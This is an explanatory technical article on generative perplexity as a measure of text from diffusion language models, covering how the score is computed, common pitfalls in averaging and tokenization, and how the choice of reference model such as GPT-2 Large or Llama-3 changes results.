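# Scoring generated text by its perplexity under a fixed reference language model

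## Judging a model by perplexity and judging a text by it

Generative perplexity scores machine-written text by how well a second, fixed language model predicts it. A low score means the text is predictable, which most papers treat as a sign of quality. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, call it the de facto standard for reporting how well diffusion language models write. These models produce a whole passage at once and refine it over many steps. The score takes its name and formula from an older measure that evaluates a model by its perplexity on human text.

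Both measures are computed over tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model takes as input and produces as output. For example, "unmasking" might be split into "un", "mask" and "ing". An autoregressive model, the kind behind GPT-2 and most chatbots, assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the tokens before it. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 0.3, "floor" 0.2 and "parliament" almost 0. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the passage.

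Over a few hundred tokens that product becomes extremely small, so in practice people add logarithms instead. A token's log-probability is zero if the model gave it probability 1, and more negative the lower the probability the model gave it. Averaging the log-probabilities over the passage and flipping the sign gives a penalty per token.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It can be read as the effective number of equally likely choices the model faced at each token. Suppose a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the same as for two tokens at 1/4 each, so the perplexity is 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 on any text.

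### Fixed text, or fixed model

Validation perplexity compares models on the same text. Researchers set aside human text that the models did not train on and measure how well each model predicts it. In *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026), for example, a small autoregressive model trained on web pages has a perplexity of 17.54 on held-out pages from the same collection. Human text always has some unpredictability that no model can remove, but the amount is the same for every model. Franca and Tong point out that a lower validation perplexity therefore shows a closer fit to human text, provided the models share the test text and tokenization. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed the measure for comparing AI developers and published OpenAI's figures for 13 models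 since GPT-3.5 on one held-out set of the company's code.

In generative perplexity, the scoring model stays fixed and the text varies. The generator, which is the system under test together with its sampling settings, writes a batch of passages, often about a thousand. An autoregressive reference model, typically GPT-2 Large, scores them. Computing the score does not require the generator's own probability for a passage.

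A model's perplexity on human text can differ widely from its generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of its own generated text under a reference model. Turok and colleagues list a validation perplexity of at most 22.98 on web text for MDLM, a diffusion language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. When Franca and Tong had MDLM generate passages in 1,024 steps, the generative perplexity was 110.5. A reported "perplexity" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which of the two it is.

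The two measures coincide when the scored passages are written by humans, because the result is then the reference model's own perplexity on human text. Papers often report this figure for comparison, and in Franca and Tong's benchmark it is 17.1 for web text.

### Why the exact probability is out of reach

Validation perplexity is the cleaner measure, but it requires the probability of a given human text under the model, which usually takes too much computation to obtain for a diffusion language model.

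Masked diffusion, the most common kind, shows the problem best. Generation starts from a row of blanks. At each step the model predicts a token for every blank, fills in one or several of them, and predicts again given the new tokens. The same text can be filled in in many orders, such as left to right, right to left, or from the middle outwards. Each order has its own probability, because the model's prediction for the third word depends on which other words are already filled in. The probability of the text is the sum over all the orders. Turok and colleagues count more than L! orders for a text of L tokens, and each one needs its own runs of the network. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, L! has 2,640 digits.

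Other designs have the same problem for different reasons. Uniform-state models corrupt text by swapping tokens for random ones, so generation starts from random tokens and may revise each one several times. A text's probability is then a sum over every sequence of intermediate drafts that could produce it. Continuous models add noise to vectors that represent tokens, and generation removes the noise and converts the vectors back into tokens at the end. Flow models, which are closely related, follow a learned path from noise to data. Franca and Tong explain that for both kinds, the probability of a text is the total probability of all the vectors that convert to it, and no formula exists for the shape of that region.

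The usual way round is a bound. The evidence lower bound, or ELBO, is a quantity that never exceeds the log-probability of the text, so the perplexity computed from it is never below the true one. (Hence "at most 22.98" for MDLM.) For masked models it is easy to estimate, and *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives the recipe:

1. Draw a masking rate between 0 and 1 at random.
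2. Hide each token of the human text with that probability.
3. Add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens, and divide by the masking rate.
4. Average over many such draws.

A small example shows why the ELBO overstates perplexity. Suppose a model fills in a two-token text one token at a time, choosing the order by coin flip, and the text has probability 0.01 when the model starts on the left and 0.04 when it starts on the right. The true probability is the average, 0.025, which gives a perplexity of about 6.3. The ELBO averages the logarithms instead, which is equivalent to using a probability of 0.02 and gives a perplexity of about 7.1. If both orders gave the same probability, the two perplexities would be equal. The error therefore depends on how much the orders disagree, not on how good the model is.

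*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) states the general point as an identity in which the true log-probability equals the ELBO plus a KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here the KL divergence compares the distribution of paths that the corruption process produces from the finished text with the distribution of paths by which the model would have arrived at that text. Nobody can generally compute this term to correct for it. It also differs between models whose paths differ in kind, so comparing a masked model with a uniform-state model by their ELBOs is unreliable.

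Sources disagree about how loose the bound is in practice. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) describes it as tight for masked models and looser for uniform-state ones, so a better perplexity may only reflect a tighter bound. Turok and colleagues call the masked bound loose, and they have exact figures to compare it with. Their method works because large masked models in current use fill blanks by a fixed rule, such as choosing the blank where the model is most confident, rather than in random order. Only one order can then lead to any particular text, so the enormous sum over orders shrinks to a single term. The method replays the generation with the true tokens in place of sampled ones and adds up their log-probabilities.

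For MDLM this gives an exact perplexity of 21.86, against the bound of 22.98. Some of the difference may come from a better order rather than slack in the bound, because the ELBO describes a model that fills blanks in random order and the exact figure describes the same network with a fixed rule. Whatever the source of the difference, the choice of measure affects comparisons between models. Turok and colleagues rescored the models from an earlier study of training compute. A masked model needed about 16 times the compute of an autoregressive model to match it when both were judged by the ELBO figure for the masked model, but about 9 times when the exact figure was used.

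The method fails when the choice of position involves any randomness, and when the sampler goes back and blanks out tokens it has already filled in. It also doesn't help with continuous models, many of which have no usable ELBO either. Kornhardt and colleagues trace part of this to self-conditioning, in which the network receives its own previous prediction as an extra input. That prediction exists only during generation and cannot be recovered for a finished human text. Dieleman (2026) reports in *Continuous diffusion language models* that almost all work on continuous models uses self-conditioning because it improves the output so much.

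### Why researchers turned to scoring samples

Generative perplexity became attractive because it requires only generated text, which any generator can produce, whatever its inner workings. Franca and Tong describe the step from a model's perplexity to generative perplexity as two substitutions. Researchers would like to know how probable human text is under the generator. Because they can't compute this, they ask instead how probable the generator's text is under the distribution of human writing. Nobody has a formula for that distribution, so they use a good autoregressive model in its place. Each substitution changes what the number measures, and Dieleman warns in particular that the second makes the evaluation inherit the strengths and weaknesses of the autoregressive model.

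Scoring a text by its perplexity also takes little compute. An autoregressive reference model needs only one pass over a finished text to give the probability of every token, as Pynadath and colleagues note. The exact method for masked models needs one pass per generation step, up to one per token.

A third advantage, which gets less attention, is that generative perplexity responds to the rule a masked model uses to fill in blanks and the number of steps it takes. The model's ELBO stays the same whatever these settings are. Users care about them because the main selling point of diffusion models is that they can write in fewer steps than there are tokens. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 passages at each setting and scored them with Llama-2 7B. Autoregressive models wrote the best-scoring text but were the slowest. Duo,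 a uniform-state model, scored best at 200 to 400 tokens per second and again above 600.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that perplexity ranks diffusion models sensibly within one family but can mislead across families. They estimate that Duo needs about 23 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same validation perplexity, and MDLM about 14 times. Yet when they trained 1.7-billion-parameter versions of all three and tuned them on school mathematics problems, Duo solved 65.8% of the test set, the autoregressive model 62.9% and MDLM 58.8%. Loose perplexity bounds are probably only part of the reason for this mismatch, because a model can also predict human text worse and still write better. Pynadath and colleagues, citing older work by Theis and colleagues, say that these two abilities tend to be independent in high dimensions.

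Today the score appears mainly in papers on diffusion and flow language models, including the many continuous ones that came out in 2026. Researchers also use it in work on watermarking, which nudges a model's word choices so that a detector can later recognise the text, and activation steering, which changes a model's internal values during generation to push the output towards some trait. In both fields, they compare the perplexity of the altered model's text with that of the original model's text to check whether the change has made the output less fluent.

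### OpenWebText and LM1B

Most of the small diffusion models in this literature, at around 150 million parameters, were trained on OpenWebText. It is a public replica of WebText, OpenAI's training set for GPT-2, and consists of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, net upvotes), a crude quality filter. Pynadath and colleagues give its size as about 9 billion tokens, close to the most that an academic budget can handle at this scale, and similar enough to the training data of larger models for the results to be informative. OpenWebText also suits GPT-2 Large as the reference model. GPT-2 Large was trained on the original WebText, so its predictions are a reasonable proxy for the text that the diffusion models are trained to imitate.

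The main alternative, the One Billion Word Benchmark (LM1B), is a set of news sentences in shuffled order, so each sentence is unrelated to the one before. According to Pynadath and colleagues, the makers shuffled it deliberately, because the question in 2013 was whether neural networks could beat simple word-count models at predicting single sentences. The shuffling does little harm to validation perplexity, since every model is tested on the same text. It is a problem for generative perplexity because a generator that had learned LM1B perfectly would change the subject with every sentence, and a reference model trained on whole web pages would give those changes low probability.

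The perplexity of human text varies with the corpus. In Franca and Tong's benchmark, real passages from OpenWebText have a perplexity of 17.1 and real passages from LM1B 56.9. Some of that difference must come from length, because the LM1B passages had 128 tokens and the OpenWebText passages 1,024, and a model predicts better with more context. New papers, including Franca and Tong's, still use LM1B. A generative perplexity means little unless the reader knows the corpus. A perplexity of 60 is close to that of human text on LM1B but about three and a half times the human figure on OpenWebText.

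## How the score is computed

Written as a formula, the generative perplexity of a text of L tokens, x₁ to x_L, is

exp( −(1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the reference model's probability for each token given the ones before it. The logarithms are natural, so the average is in nats, but any base gives the same result if the exponential uses it too.

In practice the calculation goes like this:

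1. Decode the generator's tokens into ordinary text.
2. Split that text into the reference model's own tokens.
3. Run the reference model once over them.
4. Look up the probability it gave to each token and take the logarithm.
5. Average the logarithms, flip the sign and exponentiate.

*Micro-Act* (2025), a paper on question answering, lists steps 2 to 5 for GPT-2. The first step matters because a generator and its reference model often have different vocabularies, so token number 500 stands for a different string in each. Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, decode each sample with the generator's own tokenizer and then retokenize the text with GPT-2 Large's tokenizer.

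One run of the reference model is enough because it outputs next-token probabilities for every position at once. The probability of the fifth token is in the output at the fourth position. This shift by one is easy to forget. In Lightning AI's *Perplexity*, a tutorial for a software library, GPT-2 gives "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" a perplexity of 227.28. Without the shift, the same code returns 1,929.98.

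Suppose the reference model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.4. Their negative logarithms are 1.609, 0.693, 2.996 and 0.916 nats, with a mean of 1.554. The exponential of the mean, 4.73, is the perplexity. Multiplying the probabilities (0.002), taking the fourth root (0.211) and inverting it gives the same number, so perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

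A geometric mean is sensitive to very small values. In this example, the third token accounts for almost half of the total negative log-probability. If its probability were 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the perplexity would rise from 4.73 to about 15. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the same change to one token would raise the perplexity by less than half a percent.

### Where the text begins and ends

The formula includes the probability of the first token with nothing before it, but GPT-2 needs at least one token before it can make a prediction. Many papers leave the first token unscored and divide by L − 1. Jiang and colleagues do this, as does *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026), which scores 1,023 tokens of a 1,024-token text. Others put a start token in front of the text so that the first real token can be scored, as Hugging Face's perplexity metric does by default. *Generalized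 Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) and *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (2025) leave the choice unclear, because both print a formula that includes the first token without explaining where its probability comes from.

Scoring the first token hardly changes the perplexity of a long text, but it can change that of a short text substantially. Suppose the first token has a negative log-probability of 10 nats and every other token has one of 3. Scoring the first token raises the perplexity from 20.1 to 20.2 in a text of 1,024 tokens, and from 20.1 to 40.4 in a text of ten tokens.

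Generated text can also contain markers between documents, which can be kept or removed before scoring. Developers often train these generators on web pages joined end to end with a special token between them, so the generators produce such tokens too. If a marker isn't in GPT-2's vocabulary, GPT-2's tokenizer treats it as ordinary text and splits it into several tokens. Jiang and colleagues keep the markers, but *The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes them. Keeping them could raise or lower the score, since a marker is improbable the first time it appears but easy to predict after a few appearances.

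Padding is filler that makes texts of different lengths equally long so a computer can process them together. It must be left out of the average. When Lightning AI padded its fox sentence to 20 tokens and counted the filler, the perplexity was 24,400.68 instead of 227.28. A subtler error is to average the batch averages when the batches hold different numbers of real tokens. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each batch's average by its number of scored tokens before adding up the results.

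### Text longer than the reference model can take

GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* explains that longer text is usually cut into segments of that size, which are scored separately. This tends to raise the perplexity, because the first tokens of each segment are scored without the text that came before them. Moving a 1,024-token window along one token at a time would give each token as much context as possible, but it requires running the model separately for each token. As a compromise, Hugging Face recommends moving the window in larger steps.

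Most work on diffusion language models drops everything past the reference model's length limit. Even texts generated at exactly 1,024 tokens can be cut off, because re-tokenizing can make them longer. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on LangFlow, a continuous diffusion model that they had trained with a different tokenizer. The cut-off left 96.03% of the tokens scored. When they scored the complete texts with a window that moved 512 tokens at a time, counting each token once, the perplexity went from 50.16 to 50.15. The uncertainty from having only 1,024 texts was far larger, with a 95% interval from 48.89 to 51.42.

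### Text scored after a prompt

When a generator continues a prompt, perplexity can be computed over all the tokens or over only the continuation, with the prompt kept as context. If a human-written prompt has 50 tokens at 3 nats each and the continuation has 50 tokens at 4 nats each, the perplexity is 33.1 over all the tokens and 54.6 over the continuation. The first figure is based partly on text the generator didn't write. A third option is to remove the prompt and score the continuation without it, which usually raises the perplexity because the opening words have no context.

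A scoring method can also put a prompt before the text. *Non-Markovian Discrete Diffusion with Causal Language Models* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), which presented the diffusion model CaDDi, introduced a "guided" generative perplexity. This method puts the words "Does the following sentence make sense:" before every text and then scores the text with GPT-2, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The question only changes the context in which the reference model predicts the text, and the model never generates an answer. The prompt was intended to stop repetitive output from scoring well.

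It's hard to tell whether the prompt achieves this, because the paper's comparison table lists only guided scores. Zhang and colleagues also don't specify whether the prompt's own tokens count towards the average. Even with the prompt, CaDDi's output scored better than human writing. Under GPT-2, human sentences from LM1B had a guided perplexity of 114.79, while CaDDi's had 67.59 when sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens. The prompt probably matters most for the first few words of a text, since after a few dozen tokens the text itself gives the reference model much more context.

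### Averaging over many texts

A benchmark score combines the results for hundreds of texts, and papers differ in how they average them. Suppose one text averages 2 nats per token and another 4. Averaging these values first gives 3 nats, which is a perplexity of 20.1. Exponentiating each value first gives perplexities of 7.4 and 54.6, whose mean is 31.0.

The second method, which averages the texts' perplexities, never gives a lower number than the first, which exponentiates the mean of their average nats per token. The gap grows as those averages vary more between texts. If they are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the second result is exp(σ²/2) times the first, or about 5% higher for σ = 0.3 and 65% higher for σ = 1.

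Both ways of averaging are in current use. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* averages all the logarithms before exponentiating, as do Jiang and colleagues. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* averages the perplexities of single texts, and *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* reports the average perplexity of 512 samples. Hugging Face's metric also averages the perplexities. In its documentation, three short texts have perplexities of 8.18, 33.42 and 27.01, and the code returns 22.87. Averaging the logarithms of these perplexities and then exponentiating would give 19.5.

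When texts differ in length, the score also depends on whether the average gives equal weight to each token or to each text. Suppose the text at 2 nats has 900 tokens and the text at 4 nats has 100. Weighting tokens equally gives an average of 2.2 nats and a perplexity of 9.0, while weighting texts equally gives a perplexity of 20.1, as before. Chen and colleagues weight by tokens, and Franca and Tong average within each text first. The two methods agree when all texts have the same number of scored tokens, which is roughly the case in most diffusion benchmarks.

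The middle text is the same whether texts are ranked by perplexity or its logarithm, so using a median avoids the question of when to exponentiate. The median is also unaffected by how bad the worst texts are. At 1,024 tokens, using the median instead of pooling by token seems to make little difference. For three generators, the texts Chen and colleagues chose as nearest the median had perplexities of 523.16, 216.56 and 52.17, compared with 523.26, 215.69 and 50.15 for all of each generator's texts pooled by token.

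The score can also be averaged over generation seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws). *Learning from Context* (2026) computes a perplexity for each seed and reports the mean, so its standard deviations describe how much the score varies when the same trained model generates text again. Jiang and colleagues trained each model three times, and their standard deviations describe how much the score varies between training runs.

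### Short texts, repeated spans and punctuation

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested the score on high-quality text in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* ("PLM" stands for pre-trained language model). They used GPT-2 Large to score the test portion of WikiText-2, which is drawn from Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as good or featured. After they dropped texts of fewer than three words, 2,786 texts remained, with an average length of about 87 tokens. They reasoned that a sound measure of quality should give all these texts fairly similar scores.

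Texts under 25 tokens mostly scored between 100 and 1,000, longer texts scored lower, and the values became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. Context also affects the score. In one example, a 17-token sentence about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 77.3, and the 10-token sentence after it had 187.9. The length-weighted geometric mean of the two is about 107. Scored together as one text, the sentences had a perplexity of 60.6, because the first sentence made the second much easier to predict.

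Wang and colleagues then damaged the texts on purpose by repeating the last few tokens. The average perplexity should have gone up. It went down, since a reference model gives copied text a high probability:

| Change to each text | Average perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 411.99 | |
| Last token repeated once | 235.39 | 70.17% |
| Last 5 tokens repeated 3 times | 21.85 | 0.86% |
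| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.84 | 0% |

In the second row, repeating a single token raised the perplexity of 70% of the texts, as it should, yet the average fell by more than 40%. Much of this drop seems to come from the averaging, though Wang and colleagues present it as evidence against perplexity. They took the arithmetic mean of the texts' perplexities, and the original texts had a standard deviation of 3,546 around a mean of 412, so a few extreme texts dominated the result. These were probably very short. A three-token text with a total negative log-likelihood of 27 nats has a perplexity of about 8,100, and adding one more token at 5 nats lowers it to about 3,000. The longer repetitions are much stronger evidence against perplexity, because they lowered it for almost every text.

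Punctuation also had a large effect. On a differently filtered set of the same texts, removing the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169.3 to 279.5, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690.2. A full stop at the end of a sentence is usually easy to predict, so deleting it removes a low-loss token and raises the average loss per token. In a ten-token text with a total loss of 30 nats, deleting a final full stop that contributes 0.5 nats would raise the perplexity from 20.1 to 26.5. The average perplexities in this test have the same problem with extreme values.

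The findings on length and punctuation matter less for today's benchmarks, where generators usually write 128 or 1,024 tokens. They still apply to short replies, single sentences and any comparison between systems that write texts of different lengths.

### What a paper needs to report

Franca and Tong publish the settings behind every metric in their benchmark. For generative perplexity, these cover most of the choices above:

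| Setting | Franca and Tong | Another choice in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 7B or Llama-3.2 3B (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Texts per generator | 1,024 | 512 (*Loopholing Discrete Diffusion*) |
| Length limit | 128 tokens on LM1B, 1,024 on OpenWebText | 1,024 on both (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Special tokens | none added | start token added (Hugging Face) |
| Prompt | none | a fixed question before each text (Zhang and colleagues) |
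| Averaging | logarithms first | perplexities of single texts (*Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems*) |
| Batch size | 8 | 4 or 32 (Jiang and colleagues) |

The score depends heavily on the reference model. *Unified Energy for Invariant and Independent Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 7.0 for human text under Llama-2, 9.4 under Llama-3 and 14.7 under GPT-2. Batch size should make almost no difference if the code handles padding correctly. The table could also include the numerical precision of the scoring run, which Jiang and colleagues give as 16-bit.

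A complete description of the scoring is not enough to make perplexities comparable, because the generator's settings also affect them. Franca and Tong's table gives MDLM a perplexity of 110.5 at 1,024 steps, while the table by Yan and colleagues gives 42.6 under GPT-2, a figure they took from an earlier paper. For SEDD, another diffusion model, the two tables give 110.0 and 41.5. The scoring probably explains little of the difference, since the tables nearly agree on an autoregressive model (35.3 and 35.7) and are not far apart on human text (17.1 and 14.7). More likely, the diffusion models' texts were different.

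The numerical precision of the random draws during generation may affect the score. Franca and Tong ask papers to document this precision, citing work by Zheng and colleagues on how masked diffusion models benefit from inaccurate sampling. A paper therefore needs to state the sampler's number of steps, temperature and precision alongside the scoring settings. Franca and Tong also store a record with each set of texts that identifies the exact model file, code version and computing environment.

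## Choosing the reference model

Researchers score every system in a comparison with the same reference model because different models put perplexity on different scales. Human text scores 14.7 under GPT-2 but 7.0 under Llama-2, so a generator with a perplexity of 14 would roughly match human text under GPT-2 but have twice the human perplexity under Llama-2. Letting each system score its own text would be worse. Diffusion models usually can't compute the perplexity of their own text, and a model that always wrote the same sentence would give that sentence probability 1 and get a perfect perplexity of 1.

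The reference model also has to predict human writing well. Let G be the distribution of the generator's texts, P the distribution of human writing and R the reference model. For texts of L tokens, the average over G splits like this:

E[−log R(x)] / L = E[−log P(x)] / L + E[log P(x) − log R(x)] / L

The left side is the logarithm of generative perplexity. The first term on the right is what researchers would measure if they had a perfect model of human writing, and the last term is the reference model's error. This error is averaged over the text that each generator writes, so it differs between generators and can change their ranking. An error that was the same for every generator would shift all the logarithms equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose a reference model can't track the topic for more than a few sentences. It will assign too much probability to text that drifts off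 topic, so generators that drift will score too well.

Pynadath and colleagues' first assumption in their method for comparing generators is that the reference model is good. In practice, researchers have usually taken "good" to mean larger than the generators. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, about five times as many as the typical 150-million-parameter diffusion model, but the biggest generators in this literature now have more than a billion. *Discrete Flow Matching* (Gat, Remez and colleagues, 2024) reports perplexities for 1.7-billion-parameter generators under Llama-2 and Llama-3 only.

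### GPT-2 Large or Llama-3-8B

The main arguments for GPT-2 Large are that it was trained on WebText, the dataset OpenWebText recreates, and that most earlier papers used it, so new results can be compared with old ones in the same table. It also takes very little memory to run, about 1.5 gigabytes in 16-bit precision.

Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in April 2024, predicts text much better. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, well over a thousand times the size of OpenWebText. It accepts 8,192 tokens at a time instead of 1,024, so a long passage doesn't have to be cut or scored in windows. It needs about 16 gigabytes of memory in 16-bit precision, which a single good graphics card can provide. Its weights are open, so anyone can repeat a measurement years later. A company can withdraw a model that it offers only as an online service, as OpenAI did with its original GPT-3 models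 in January 2024. The base version is a better choice than the chat version, because training a model to act as a chat assistant changes the probabilities it gives to ordinary prose.

At benchmark lengths, Llama-3-8B should be only slightly worse as a stand-in for OpenWebText than a model trained only on that kind of web page, even though its training data also includes code and other languages. Suppose such pages make up a thousandth of a model's training mix, and the model predicts them as well as a specialist would once it has identified them. Having to identify them adds at most ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, to the total negative log-likelihood of each text. This raises perplexity by at most about 0.7% over 1,024 tokens, but by up to 41% over 20 tokens, so the difference could matter more for single sentences.

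A more serious problem is that a large model may have memorised the human text used for comparison. OpenWebText is public, and Llama-3's training data very likely contains many of the same pages. Taylor and McCoy's comparison of 18 open models on WikiText-2 may show how large the effect can be. The test text has a perplexity of 6.4 under Llama 3.1 8B and 2.8 under Llama 3.1 70B, while the trend they fitted across model sizes predicts about 3.4 for the larger model. Memorised Wikipedia articles could explain the difference, though one model's deviation from a trend is weak evidence. Memorisation lowers the perplexity of human text but not of newly generated text, so it makes generators look further from human writing than they are. GPT-2 Large has a milder version of the same problem.

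Papers from 2026 use different reference models. Franca and Tong, Pynadath and colleagues, and *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* use GPT-2 Large. Sahoo and colleagues use Llama-2 7B, and Yan and colleagues list three reference models side by side. Fu and Fan (2026), in *A Time-Reparameterized Cumulative Intensity Extrapolation Sampler for Discrete Flow Matching*, put GPT-2 perplexities in their main tables and Llama-3 perplexities in an appendix. Newer open models would serve as well. On WikiText-2, Google's Gemma 3 12B predicts slightly better than Llama 3.1 8B.

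The choice of reference model matters most when systems have similar scores. With 8 sampling steps, Fu and Fan's sampler gives a masked model's text a perplexity of 252, compared with 481 for the best competing sampler. Hardly any reasonable reference model would reverse that ranking. With 256 steps, the perplexities are 135.9 and 139.4, a 2.5% difference, which is about the sampling error that Chen and colleagues found for 1,024 texts.

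### "Llama-3" is not one model

A column headed "Llama-3" can refer to models of very different strength. Gat and colleagues mean the 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues use the same heading for Llama-3.2-3B, a later and smaller one. In Taylor and McCoy's measurements, the same human text has these perplexities:

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.2 |
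| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8 |

All four models share a tokenizer, so the differences in perplexity come from the models themselves. Going from 8 billion parameters to 3 billion raises the perplexity by 26%, which is larger than many reported improvements over earlier work. The name "GPT-2" is just as ambiguous, since OpenAI released it in four sizes, from about 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

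### The same texts under three reference models

Gat and colleagues ran the clearest published test of how much the choice of reference model changes a ranking. They trained their own flow model and several earlier designs at 150 million parameters on OpenWebText, sampled from each without adjusting the temperature, and scored the output with three reference models. The earlier designs included SEDD, by Lou and colleagues, and diffusion models by Savinov, Campbell, Han, Austin and their colleagues. The table shows each system at its largest number of steps, 1,024 for most, and includes only the better of the two flow models.

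| Text | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human (OpenWebText) | 7.0 | 9.4 | 14.7 |
| Gat and colleagues | 22.3 | 31.9 | 28.1 |
| SEDD | 27.2 | 43.9 | 40.5 |
| Campbell and colleagues | 28.7 | 46.5 | 43.0 |
| Savinov and colleagues | 29.5 | 45.1 | 34.7 |
| Autoregressive model | 31.4 | 54.8 | 45.3 |
| Han and colleagues | 73.3 | 203.1 | 99.2 |
| Austin and colleagues | 697.6 | 768.8 | 837.8 |

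Only one generator moves relative to the others when the reference model changes. The 2021 model by Savinov and colleagues ranks second under GPT-2, third under Llama-3 and fourth under Llama-2. Its perplexity is lower than SEDD's under GPT-2 (34.7 against 40.5) but slightly higher under both Llama models. Its texts reuse words more than human texts do (a unigram entropy of 5.2 against 7.7, apparently in bits), and GPT-2 plausibly penalizes this repetition less than the Llama models do.

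The differences between the reference models are small compared with the effect of numerical precision in sampling. Gat and colleagues repeated the test with random draws in double precision, because ordinary precision can have an effect similar to lowering the temperature. SEDD's perplexity under GPT-2 rose from 40.5 to 109.5, while the figures for Savinov's model stayed the same, so Savinov's model then had much lower perplexity than SEDD under all three reference models. Precision probably also explains why Franca and Tong's figure for SEDD, which is close to the double-precision result, differs from the one in Yan and colleagues' table, which is close to the ordinary result.

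Llama-3, the stronger reference model, also separates human and machine text more sharply. The autoregressive model's text has 3.1 times the perplexity of human text under GPT-2 and 5.8 times under Llama-3. Llama-3 predicts human text better than GPT-2 does, but it predicts the small model's text worse. Part of the reason may be that the small generators resemble GPT-2, since they were trained on a copy of its training data and use its vocabulary.

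*Logit-KL Flow Matching* (Sevriugov, Dragunov and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of moving from noise to text during training, and these also rank in the same order under every reference model. Text from the paper's own method had a perplexity of 41 under Llama-2, 53 under GPT-3 and 62 under GPT-2, while text from the weakest method had perplexities of 1,344, 15,418 and 13,881. The weakest method's perplexity was 33 times the best method's under Llama-2 but 224 times under GPT-2. Ratios between perplexities are therefore no easier to compare across reference models than the perplexities themselves.

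### Tokenizers change the scale

Llama-3 is a better model than Llama-2, yet human text has a higher perplexity under Llama-3. Much of the difference arises because perplexity is measured per token. Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens contains more whole words and longer pieces than Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000, so Llama-3 splits the same passage into fewer tokens, and each one accounts for more of the passage's total unpredictability.

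The way to remove the effect is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters:

nats per character = (number of tokens × ln perplexity) / number of characters

Suppose a passage has 4,500 characters, which Llama-3 splits into 1,000 tokens and Llama-2 into 1,152. At a perplexity of 9.4, Llama-3's total loss on the passage is 1,000 × ln 9.4 ≈ 2,241 nats. At a perplexity of 7.0, Llama-2's is 1,152 × ln 7.0 ≈ 2,242 nats. Both come to 0.498 nats per character. So if Llama-3's tokens are about 15% longer, the two models predict human text equally well, and their perplexities differ only because perplexity is measured per token.

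Taylor and McCoy's token counts suggest that 15% is about right. They use an equivalent correction, raising one model's perplexity to the power of the ratio of token counts to convert it to another model's tokens. Mixtral, whose vocabulary is the same size as Llama-2's, splits WikiText-2 into 13.8% more tokens than Llama-3 does. If Llama-2 behaves similarly, its 7.0 for human text becomes 7.0 to the power 1.138, or 9.2, close to Llama-3's 9.4. The same correction turns SEDD's 27.2 into 42.9, where Llama-3 gives 43.9, and the autoregressive model's 31.4 into 50.5, where Llama-3 gives 54.8. The two Llamas therefore agree much more closely after the correction than before it. The correction fails for the near-gibberish of Austin and colleagues' model, probably because such text breaks into tokens quite differently from Wikipedia prose.

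In Taylor and McCoy's comparison on WikiText-2, the correction raises the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B by 21.6%, from 4.10 to 4.99, and that of Gemma 3 27B from 4.74 to 4.90. Mixtral appears to predict the text better before the correction, but Gemma is slightly ahead after it. They chose a simple correction because it needs only token counts and works with existing software. It assumes that the total information in a text stays the same however the text is split into tokens, which is only approximately true.

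A tokenizer can also affect comparisons under a single reference model, because some texts break into more tokens than others. Suppose one rare word is a single token with a negative log-probability of 10 nats. Another rare word might split into three tokens with values of 10, 0.5 and 0.5 nats, since the end of a long word is easy to guess from its beginning. The second word is less probable in total, but it averages 3.7 nats per token instead of 10. Text full of unusual names and long technical words can therefore get a lower perplexity than its total probability justifies. Dividing the total negative log-probability by the number of characters reduces the problem, but papers on diffusion language models almost always report perplexity per token.

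### Reference models score their own text well

If a reference model takes part in the comparison that it scores, it has a built-in advantage. Gat and colleagues had Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and several 1.7-billion-parameter models continue the openings of 1,000 OpenWebText passages, and scored the continuations with both Llamas:

| Continuations written by | Scored by Llama-2 | Scored by Llama-3 |
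| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 6.4 | 7.3 |
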